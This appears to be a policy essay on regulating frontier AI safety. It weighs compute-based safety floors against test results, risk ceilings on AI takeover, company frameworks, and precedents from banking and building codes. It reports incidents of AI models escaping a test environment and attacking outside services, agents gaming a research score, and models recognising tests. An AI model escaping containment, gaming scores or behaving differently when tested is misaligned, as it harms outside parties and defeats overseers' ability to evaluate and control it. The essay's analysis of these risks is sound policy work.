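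Incidents are the most direct evidence of harm, but judging companies by how many they report can penalize honest ones. IFP describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over a computing cluster and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic and AISI later reported similar but less complex incidents. Suppose one company has ten incidents and detects nine, while another has 20 and detects five. The safer company reports nearly twice as many. A legal limit on reported incidents would give both companies a reason to look less hard for them. IFP wants Congress to create a duty to report each incident, which avoids this problem if the law penalizes companies for hiding incidents but not for having them.

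### A safety problem with a single score

A rule could also require progress in safety research itself. Anthropic's study of AI agents working on an open safety problem is the best test of whether a number can measure such progress. The 97% and 23% figures mentioned earlier come from that study.

The agents looked for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

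PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score).

The best possible score is the strong model's score when it is trained on correct answers. If the weak teacher scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%, a student that scores 70% has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.5.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a task that involved predicting which chat response people would prefer. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, proposing their own ideas, running experiments and sharing results. They reached 0.97. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, since they could invent new methods and submit unlimited answers for scoring.

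The agents also tried to game the score. On math problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. On coding problems, one ran the code to see whether it worked. Others used the scoring system to work out some of the correct answers, or tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored best. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and patching the setup led to new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as about ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the company detected and disqualified these entries.

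The agents' best method carried over to new kinds of tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 in math and 0.47 in coding, where the score was about double what people had achieved. Another top method reached 0.75 in math but made results worse in coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary calls the method tested here the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues report that it had a PGR of 0.78 on the original task, so the trial provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

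If a law had required a PGR of 0.9, Anthropic could have complied for about $18,000, the cost of the agents' work, without making any product safer. A requirement for the same score on secret data and full-sized models would be much harder to game. But someone would first have to find a safety problem that matters and has a single objective score. Most alignment problems don't suit such scoring, and Anthropic says it chose this one because it was unusually well suited.

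### Models that recognize a test

All these measurements assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, but models can often tell the two apart. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work, it labeled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests and 5.38% of those from real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal representations of six models and found that all six represented tests and real use differently.

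Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models refused more requests when their responses mentioned being in a test. This could make them look safer than they are, though requests that look like tests may also simply be more suspicious. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a model's awareness of a test shifted its behavior, but the size and direction of the shift varied between models. It also cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed models' remarks about being in a test and saw at most small effects. But a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, so those results don't rule out a larger effect from recognizing the test.

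A result can be unusable if the model even might have recognized the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. Under a law that made release conditional on such an assessment, the regulator would have to decide whether a missing result counts as a failure. If it doesn't, a company whose model recognizes every test could release it without an assessment.

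More realistic tests reduce the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, which begin with real conversations, signs of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. This approach works best for ordinary conversations. A test of whether an agent would seize control of a data center can't start from records of real cases, and letting the agent try to seize a real data center would be reckless.

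### Three million trials without a failure

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If 300 trials produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1%, and after 3,000 it is probably below 0.1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. At that rate, a product with 100 million conversations a day would still fail up to 100 times a day. That might be acceptable for rude replies, but not for instructions that could kill thousands of people.

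A system can be much safer than the limit and still fail such a test. If its true rate is one in 2 million, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it would need a true rate of about one in 58 million. A longer test would fail fewer safe systems. With 15 million trials, the rule could allow up to eight failures and still show that the rate is below one in a million, and the system at half the limit would pass about two-thirds of the time.

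The trials also have to be independent. If a tester makes 3 million conversations by rewording 1,000 scenarios, and a model's failures depend mostly on the scenario, the test may show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Grading errors matter too, since the upper bound doubles to 6/n if the grader misses half of all failures.

Cost and time also limit the method. Running 3 million short conversations at a cent each would cost $30,000. Running 3 million long agent tasks at $20 each would cost $60 million, and the developer might replace the model before the test ended.

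Williams and colleagues suggest saving trials by concentrating on the situations where failures are most likely. Suppose only 1% of conversations touch on dangerous subjects. If a tester runs 30,000 of these and sees no failures, the results show a failure rate below one in 10,000 for such conversations, and below one in a million overall. But the overall figure assumes that the other 99% never produce a failure, which the tester can't confirm without the large test that the shortcut was meant to avoid.

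Random trials can't show that a model is safe from misuse, however many are run, because attackers don't choose their requests at random. Even if a failure would occur only once in a billion ordinary conversations, an attacker might find it in an afternoon and then repeat it. Random trials can also miss a model that would act against its operators only when a rare opportunity arose. The trials would have to include that opportunity, and the testers may not know what it is.

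### What a law could require now

Resistance to misuse is the strongest candidate for a legal requirement. A law could name a few severe harms, require outside experts to attack each model for a set number of hours or up to a set cost, and limit how many harmless requests the model may refuse. In FAR.AI's comparison, two of the four models withstood attack and two were broken at low cost, so such a rule would be achievable but would still require some companies to improve. The regulator would have to raise the standard as attackers improved.

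Limits are also feasible for misbehavior that occurs at a rate of about one in 1,000 or higher. For rarer misbehavior, the best available forecasts have a 21-fold error, which is too large to decide whether a company has broken the law. The law could instead require a company to publish its forecast before release, then measure the actual rate and explain any large miss. It could also require a monitor to catch a minimum share of attacks that an outside team prepares, and require specific security protections and prompt incident reports.

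No current test can show that a model has no hidden aims, or that the chance of a catastrophe is below one in a million. Audits with planted flaws, tests that a model recognizes as tests, and scores on research problems can inform a regulator's judgment, but a company shouldn't be able to satisfy the law just by passing them. A bad result deserves more weight than a good one. Finding a real hidden loyalty in a model is a strong reason to stop its release, even if the audit misses such loyalties four times in ten.

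## Results-based rules in practice

Governments have required results in other industries for decades, with a mixed record. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting about 482,000 diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. The software used clues such as how little the steering wheel moved, since it hardly moves when a car is tested on rollers. During a test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had sold about 11 million cars with such software worldwide.

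The limit was clear and the laboratory instruments were accurate, but regulators tested the cars only in conditions that the software could recognize. Engineers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in two Volkswagens that met the standard in the laboratory, and measured emissions 5 to 35 times the limit on the road (Thompson, Carder et al., 2014). The European Union added road tests in 2017. For AI, the equivalent is checking how a model behaves after release. This is especially useful because many models can recognize a test even when their developers haven't cheated.

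### Banks, leaking homes and bottle caps

Banks must hold more capital against riskier loans. Since 2007, large European banks have been able to use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower is to default, and a lower estimate reduces the capital they must hold. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, by Behn, Haselmann and Vig, examines how German banks used this option. The banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under both systems within the same bank.

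The 2016 working paper reports that the banks' models predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual ones. Loans made under the new system defaulted more often than loans made under the old one, yet required less capital. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that loan officers knew the risk was higher than the models implied. Supervisors had approved the models, but a supervisor can't easily tell an optimistic model from an accurate one before the loans go bad. A later banking rule limits how much a bank can reduce its required capital by using its own models.

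New Zealand's Building Act of 1991 replaced detailed construction rules with vaguely defined results. A wall, for example, had to keep out water that could cause damage. Builders adopted new wall designs and, later, untreated timber frames, which rot quickly when wet. A 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers report for the government estimated that about 42,000 homes leaked (plausible range 22,000 to 89,000), at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion. The leaks often took years to appear, and by then many builders had gone out of business. In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, May (2003) blames weak accountability as well as the code. Local councils and private certifiers had approved designs without good evidence that they would stay dry.

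Rules that require a result have also worked. Since the early 1970s, American medicine bottles have had to pass a test with children. In the standard version, at least 85% of the children must fail to open the package in five minutes, and at least 80% must still fail after someone shows them how. About 90% of adults must be able to open it. Manufacturers can use any design that passes. Rodgers (1996) estimated that such packaging cut deaths of young children from swallowing prescription medicines by 45%, or about 460 deaths from 1974 to 1992. Viscusi (1984) found no clear benefit for aspirin, possibly because parents became less careful, so the size of the effect is open to dispute.

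Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2003) argue that performance-based regulation works only if the government can specify, measure and monitor the result. The bottle test meets all three conditions, and it measures the result on the people the rule is meant to protect. When results are hard to measure and companies differ too much for one prescribed method, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) suggest that regulators should make companies plan for their own risks, and should then check those plans. The first AI safety laws mostly take this approach.

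### Company safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's own plan for handling dangerous abilities in its models. It sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards the company intends to have when a model crosses them. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed.

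The early versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* came close to an outcome requirement. In May 2025, the policy allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if stronger safeguards were in place. Anthropic had also committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that in October 2024 the company replaced a provision for using 1% of compute to draw out a model's abilities during tests with a general duty to match the effort that attackers would probably make. Anthropic reasoned that specific methods may go out of date, which is a fair argument against fixed amounts. But an auditor can check whether testers used 1% of compute much more easily than whether they tried as hard as an attacker would.

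In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its next security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it announced that it was applying the standard to a new model. It argued that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past safeguards, and very little from the few employees who might steal a model. That may be right, but the company did not need a regulator's approval to change its standard.

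In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment and moved protection against the most capable state hackers into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. The company argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. Its second reason, which applies to any rule of this kind, was that it had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger burdensome safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, though people could easily get the impression that it was binding.

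Other companies have made similar changes. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about such limits than to leave promises in place that it won't keep. They also suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, a promise it could keep whatever its competitors did.

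The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has changed most often:

| Date of policy | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: automating an entry-level researcher's work, and dramatically speeding up progress |
| February 2026 | Fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| July 2026 | Replacing all research staff at a competitive cost, or progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI |

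Anthropic admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July version, crossing it mostly triggers more work, including ambitious security projects, detailed logging of AI development and outside review of the company's risk reports. Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors. In those cases, the delay would last until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

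### What California and the EU require

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarizes two sets of rules that now give these frameworks legal force. Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a framework and follow it, or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. It must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

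SB 53 lets each company set its own level of safety. The company can also change its safety framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. A developer that promises strong security and falls short can be fined, while one that promised little may have complied in full. Company lawyers will therefore prefer modest promises, particularly about results the company can't fully control.

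The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Meta declined to sign and must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Signatories must define the level of risk they consider acceptable and go ahead with a model only if its risks are within that level. The Code is stricter than SB 53 about testing. For a new frontier model, a developer should normally bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

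The Code also contains requirements about effort. It recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release and requires that they have adequate compute and staff. Whether compute is "adequate" is hard to check, unlike the 20 days, so a small absolute minimum for testing would make that part of the Code easier to enforce.

### How close to two

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which gives the company's safety case for its models, is a good test of what happens when a company judges its own results. The section on whether the models might act against the company's interests rests on eight main claims, such as that unknown severe misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely". The four claims supporting that one are all worded more weakly, as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak reasons can together make a strong case if they are independent,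 but a reader has to judge whether these are.

In an earlier report, in February, Anthropic claimed that its models posed very low catastrophic risk by automating research. METR, the outside evaluator, had already examined this claim in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and didn't think the report adequately supported it.

The dispute over the August report was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had publicly put the factor at less than two, though its private estimate was only just below that. In November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI accounted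 for roughly 80% of the increase in Anthropic's pace by October.

Both descriptions could be honest, since METR's estimate was very uncertain. The uncertainty mattered because Anthropic's policy had a threshold at two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but was writing independently and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. In a securities filing that same week, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

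The German banks also estimated a risk that determined their own obligations, but researchers could later check those estimates against actual defaults. Nobody can rerun Anthropic's year without AI to find the true factor, so the public had to rely on an outsider who had seen the private report, and waited almost three months for the outsider's view.

### A ceiling on estimated risk

Under the AI Futures Project's proposed rule, outside assessors would estimate the risk instead of the company doing so. The government would appoint several assessors and give them the same access as employees. Each would estimate the chance that a company's work over some coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require the average to stay below a ceiling. The AI Futures Project gives 1% a month as an example.

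Suppose three assessors estimate 0.2%, 0.8% and 3%. With equal weights, the average is 1.3% and the company has to change something. If the most worried assessor gets only 10% of the weight and the others share the rest equally, the average is 0.75% and the company can carry on. Whoever chooses the assessors and weights therefore has a lot of influence over the outcome.

The 1% comes from what the group thinks the United States could achieve while staying ahead of China, not from a view of how much risk is acceptable. In its example, which Gan's simulations borrowed, the rule lowers the chance of takeover during an 18-month takeoff from 75% to about 40%. With three companies, there are 54 company-months in which something could go wrong. If r is the monthly risk from each company, then

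(1 − r)^54 = 0.6, which gives r ≈ 0.94%.

A risk ceiling of 1% per company per month gives a total risk of 42% over an 18-month takeoff. A full-speed takeoff corresponds to about 2.5% per company per month, so companies would have to slow down to meet the ceiling, but the calculation keeps the takeoff at 18 months. The total risk also depends on the number of companies.

| Companies | Length of takeoff | Chance of takeover at 1% per company per month |
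|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 months | 42% |
| 3 | 30 months | 60% |
| 5 | 18 months | 60% |
| 5 | 30 months | 78% |

Three companies would each have to stay below about 0.57% a month to keep the total risk at 40% over 30 months. The group expects the early months to carry less risk than later ones, so it would set the monthly maximum above 1%. That is safe only if companies don't use the full allowance in the early months. A budget for the whole takeoff, divided among the companies, would solve these problems and remove the advantage a company could gain by splitting in two.

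Even a 1% risk is very high by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project points out that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% risk spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times higher per hour, and the event would be far worse.

### What a risk ceiling rewards

The group says a ceiling's main advantage is that it rewards any change that lowers risk. Suppose a company could switch to a method that needs ten times as much compute but lets people read the model's reasoning. Under a percentage floor, the company gets no credit unless the extra compute counts as safety effort. Under a ceiling, the switch lowers the assessors' risk estimates and gives the company room to do other things. The company would also have a reason to withdraw a model that tried to shape its successor's aims, whereas under a compute rule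 it could leave that model running.

This works only if the assessors can tell the difference, and the group admits that their estimates would be subjective. Companies would press the assessors for lower numbers, and a government could influence the estimates to punish a company it disliked. Actual results can't settle disputes over the estimates, as they can for loans, because an AI takeover would happen once or not at all.

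A monthly ceiling also gives companies little reason to do long-term research, and better assessors wouldn't change that. A project that might explain in two years how models form goals does nothing to lower this month's estimate. A company close to the ceiling would move its researchers to monitoring and access controls, which lower the estimate at once. In Gan's simulations, too, a monthly ceiling failed to make companies do the early research that mattered most. A percentage floor protects such research better, provided managers don't fill the quota with other work.

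The AI Futures Project always thought a risk ceiling would need more preparation than compute rules. By November 2026, its blog had published *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, in which Westover (2026) argues against relying on one at all for now. Westover writes that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Because the pressure to continue would be great, auditors would probably approve dangerous models anyway, giving the companies an official stamp of approval. A rule that blocks only dangerous deployments would also miss other risks, such as the theft of a company's methods.

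Westover adds that such a rule discourages companies from testing models on tasks where they might behave badly, since a bad result could stop them. Companies have had a similar incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. As a stopgap, Westover prefers limits that are simple to check, such as a six-month delay before a new model can help with AI research.

### Amodei's principles for legislation

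Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a less demanding version of results-based regulation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He sets out five principles for a law, starting with risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with roughly an employee's access and judges whether its safety practices are adequate. The AI Futures Project wants similar access for its assessors, but the two proposals use it differently.

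| | Risk ceiling | Amodei's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Outside assessors | The company, plus mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders |
| When | For each coming period of the company's work | Whenever it starts training or internally using a new frontier model |
| What insiders do | Estimate the chance of takeover | Check that safety practices are adequate and work as described |
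| What can stop the company | An average estimate above the ceiling | A government finding of unacceptable risk |

Amodei does not set a numerical threshold for unacceptable risk. This avoids false precision but gives officials more discretion, which Amodei would limit with a well-defined administrative process. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project supports all three of the first principles. It thinks contested judgments about blocking models are unavoidable given the state of risk assessment, but it would still rather give the government the power to block them than trust the companies.

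Amodei argues that a company that follows the law should still be liable for harm it causes through a lack of reasonable care (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). This liability gives a company that has passed every required test some reason to address a danger it knows the tests missed. The incentive is weaker for catastrophic harm, because the damage could cost far more than any company owns.

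Embedded evaluation is the part that has been tried most, though only recently. When METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, it worked from the internal report alone. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. Under terms that Anthropic announced in October 2026, six METR staff have employee-like access, and the company can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. A law would have to set such terms, because a company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it.

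Under Amodei's fourth principle, a company would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The rule doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of risk, though an agency would still have to decide which models are much stronger. The agency could then check compliance using only dates and the company's usage records. Lifland estimates that applying the wait to every model improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has begun a voluntary trial of a 14-day wait.

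## Rules that combine an effort floor with credit for results

A percentage floor gives a company no credit for finding a cheap way to make its models safe, and an outcome requirement leaves the public unprotected if the test is wrong. A hybrid rule is meant to address both weaknesses. It sets an amount of safety effort and a safety test, and specifies how the test result affects the company's obligations.

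### Four combinations

The middle developer in the earlier examples has 200,000 units of research compute. Suppose a full floor requires 20% of it (40,000 units) and a reduced floor 8% (16,000 units). A legislature could tie these amounts to a certified test in at least four ways.

| Rule | Owed after a pass | Owed after a failure | Owed with no usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The floor falls after a pass | 16,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
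| The floor rises after a failure | 16,000 | 40,000 | 16,000 |
| Either the effort or the result is enough | 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| The company needs both | 16,000 | 16,000, and no release | 16,000, and no release |

A floor that falls after a pass and one that rises after a failure require the same of any company with a clear result. Without a clear result, the company faces the higher floor under the first rule and the lower floor under the second. Results are sometimes missing, since at least one evaluator has declined to assess a model that seemed to recognize its tests. The first rule gives the company a reason to get tested and to make its model easy to evaluate, while the second gives it a reason to delay testing.

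The either-or rule suits a company with a cheap and effective safety method, which can pass the test and then has no further obligation. But the rule also lets a company that fails the test release its model after doing 40,000 units of research. Requiring both the research and a passing result prevents this, but a safe model that wrongly fails the test then stays off the market however much research the company does.

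### What a pass is worth

If the floor falls after a model passes the test, the company can use 24,000 more units a year for capability research. This can give it a reason to do real safety work. Suppose 30,000 units of research would remove the flaws that the test looks for. The company would do that research, because the floor would otherwise require 40,000 units. But it might also be able to get the model through with 5,000 units of training on questions that resemble the test, without removing the flaws.

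| How the company complies | Real safety research | Left for capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the test | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| Passes by removing the flaws | 30,000 | 170,000 |
| Trains for the test, and the training counts as safety effort | 11,000 | 184,000 |
| Trains for the test, and the training doesn't count | 16,000 | 179,000 |

Training for the test is the company's best choice in either case. If the training counts, real safety research falls to little more than a quarter of what a plain 20% floor would have produced, so a hybrid rule with a bad test can be worse than a floor alone.

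Refusing to count such training also makes the test harder to exploit. The company would then have to do 16,000 units of safety work in addition to training for the test, so it would prefer to remove the flaws if that training took more than 14,000 units. The threshold would be 30,000 units if the training counted. An auditor would still have to tell training for the test apart from safety work.

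A company might also take the test repeatedly, hoping to pass by luck. At the 10% chance of a lucky pass assumed earlier, each attempt is worth 2,400 units on average, so if a test cost less than that, the company would keep paying for attempts for as long as the rule allowed.

### A single cutoff or gradual credit

Suppose the test gives a score from 0 to 100. The rule could set a pass mark of 80, or it could lower the requirement by 600 units for each point above 60.

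| Score | Cutoff at 80 | Gradual credit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 70 | 40,000 | 34,000 |
| 79 | 40,000 | 28,600 |
| 80 | 16,000 | 28,000 |
| 90 | 16,000 | 22,000 |
| 100 | 16,000 | 16,000 |

With the cutoff, moving from 79 to 80 lowers the requirement by 24,000 units, and no other one-point gain changes it. A company that scores 50 may decide that 80 is out of reach, and one that scores 85 has no reason to improve. A small testing error near the cutoff can also change the requirement by 24,000 units, while a three-point error under gradual credit changes it by at most 1,800. Gradual credit therefore gives the company less reason to pressure the certifier over a borderline score.

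Gradual credit rewards almost any trick that adds a few points, and it makes little sense where partial safety isn't worth much. A model that resists attack for five hours instead of one may score higher, but someone who wants instructions for a weapon will spend the extra four hours. For harms like this, the rule could require a model to meet a cutoff before release and give gradual credit only above it.

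### Remaining floors, expiry and withdrawal

The 8% that remains after a pass covers work the test doesn't measure, such as research on hidden aims or on models much stronger than today's. Cutting the floor from 20% to 8% makes sense only if a pass makes about 60% of the required work unnecessary, which is hard to believe of any test now available. Passing a good test of resistance to misuse might justify a cut from 20% to 17%. The remaining floor also keeps a safety team in place. A company that passed and then moved all its safety researchers to other work couldn't quickly rebuild the team if its next model failed.

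A certificate needs an expiry date because models and attackers change. Expiry also affects how a company chooses to pass. Suppose a lasting fix costs 50,000 units once and works on every later version of the test, while a trick costs 15,000 and works on only one version. If a certificate lasts four years, the trick is much cheaper. If the company faces a new version every year, it needs four tricks over the same period, which cost 60,000, more than the fix. Expiry has this effect only if the certifier changes the test each time and keeps each version secret. A much stronger model should also need a new certificate, even if the old one hasn't expired.

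After a serious incident, a regulator could withdraw the credit and restore the full 40,000 units. It could also demand the 24,000 units that the company saved in each year when the certificate was wrong. Both steps give the company a reason to hide incidents, so the penalty for hiding one has to be larger than the lost credit. The steps should apply only to incidents of the kind that the test was meant to prevent. A leak of customer data, for example, is weak evidence that a certificate for resisting biological misuse was wrong.

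### Precedents in banking, building and data security

Banking rules already limit credit for results. The Basel Committee's output floor, agreed in 2017, applies to banks that use their own models to calculate risk-weighted assets, the total on which their capital requirement depends. A bank can't use its models to lower that total below 72.5% of what the standard formula gives. If the formula gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. If the models give $80 billion, the floor has no effect.

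A bank can therefore gain a reduction of at most 27.5%, compared with 60% in the AI example. Under the same limit, the developer's floor could fall from 20% to no lower than 14.5%, or 29,000 units. Regulators chose this limit after long experience with models that could make loans look safer than they were, as in the German study. AI safety tests have a much shorter record, which is a reason to give them less credit than bank models get.

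Direct evidence on the output floor will take years, because the European Union's floor started at 50% in 2025 and won't reach 72.5% until 2030. But the floor will predictably give some banks a reason to choose riskier loans. A bank at the floor needs the same capital for two loans with the same standard weight, even if its models show that one is much safer, and the riskier loan usually pays more interest. An AI developer that has already reached 8% would likewise gain nothing from making its models even safer.

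Building codes often let a builder either follow a listed solution or show that a different design performs well enough, as Australia's does. Shergold and Weir, who reviewed Australia's system for its building ministers in 2018, recommended a more robust process for approving alternative designs after construction, when a builder may just be trying to justify a mistake.

England offered builders a similar choice for the outer walls of tall residential buildings. They could use materials that barely burn, or show that a complete wall system had passed a large fire test. In 2014, the manufacturer Celotex failed this test with a wall containing its insulation. It passed a second test after adding fire-resistant boards, which it did not disclose to customers. Builders later put the insulation on Grenfell Tower in London, where a fire killed 72 people in 2017, although another company's cladding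 panels were the main cause of the fire's spread. In 2018, the government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new residential buildings above 18 meters, so builders could no longer rely on the test for most of them. It kept the test option where a failure would do less harm.

A 2018 Ohio law rewards security effort with a safe harbor, a legal defense for companies that suffer a data breach. The defense applies to tort claims (lawsuits over harm) that a company failed to take reasonable security measures, if the company had and followed a written security program that reasonably conformed to a recognized standard. It doesn't cover other claims, such as breach of contract. The program must suit the company's size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data, but the law doesn't specify a budget. When a standard changes, companies generally have a year to conform to the new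 version.

Other states have since copied parts of Ohio's law. *Liability Rules and Standards*, from the US government agency NTIA, notes that a national cybersecurity strategy also recommended safe harbors. There is little public evidence that Ohio's safe harbor has reduced breaches. The defense matters only once someone sues, and companies had other reasons to improve their security over the same years.

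### What the AI texts contain

None of the AI laws, codes and proposals described here sets a numerical floor on safety effort. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest, by requiring signatories to give the people responsible for managing severe risks "appropriate" resources, including staff, money, information and compute. In effect, the Code also gives a small credit for results, because it exempts models similar to a safe one from outside evaluation.

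California considered a much larger credit. Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, private bodies approved by the attorney general would have certified AI models. Certification would have been a defense against claims for injury and property damage, except claims of intentional misconduct, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The certifier's approval would have expired after three years, and the attorney general could have revoked it if a certified model caused significant harm, which would have given certifiers a reason to avoid wrong certificates. But applicants for approval would have audited their own independence from the AI industry, and the bill's sponsor, the nonprofit Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

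After the bill stalled, Fathom's co-founder told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that a new version would change the type of legal protection. The version that became law on September 9, 2026 offers almost no legal protection. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The state has until 2028 to write criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs), and no company has to hire one. California will also set up a registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

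The legal scholar Gabriel Weil describes other versions in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). Connecticut has created a pilot program with up to five IVOs, whose certificates help a company in court but don't fully protect it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed IVOs to audit how they manage risk. Virginia is studying the idea.

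In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a federal plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It would have a regulator set minimum standards for company safety frameworks and update them in cycles. The required effort could fall if better science justified looser technical requirements, but the margin of safety could never be smaller than in the previous cycle. If a developer demonstrates a stronger safeguard, the regulator may require more in the next cycle. This could discourage companies from demonstrating such safeguards, though a leader might welcome a standard that its rivals would struggle to meet.

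Under ARI's plan, no test result would protect a developer from lawsuits. Developers would report every quarter how much of their compute goes to autonomous AI work in each of four categories, one of which covers safety, evaluation and oversight. This reporting requirement would not set a floor and would leave out research led by people, but it would give Congress some of the figures it would need to set one. The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

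OpenAI's June 2026 federal proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, asks for annual outside audits and says liability rules should not provide "blanket safe harbors". The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test the most capable models before release and recommend changes, but could not block a model. If the center missed its deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. That is fair to the developer, but an underfunded center would leave the public with little protection, because a missing result would count as a pass.

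The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker still. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. It lists four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the promise to "empower an internal team". A company with 10,000 employees could keep that promise with a team of three. Amodei says the Accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, but an ordinary auditor would also satisfy its wording.

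Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the Accord's signatories had already adopted several of its practices. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the Accord creates no regulatory requirements, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

### The case against safe harbors

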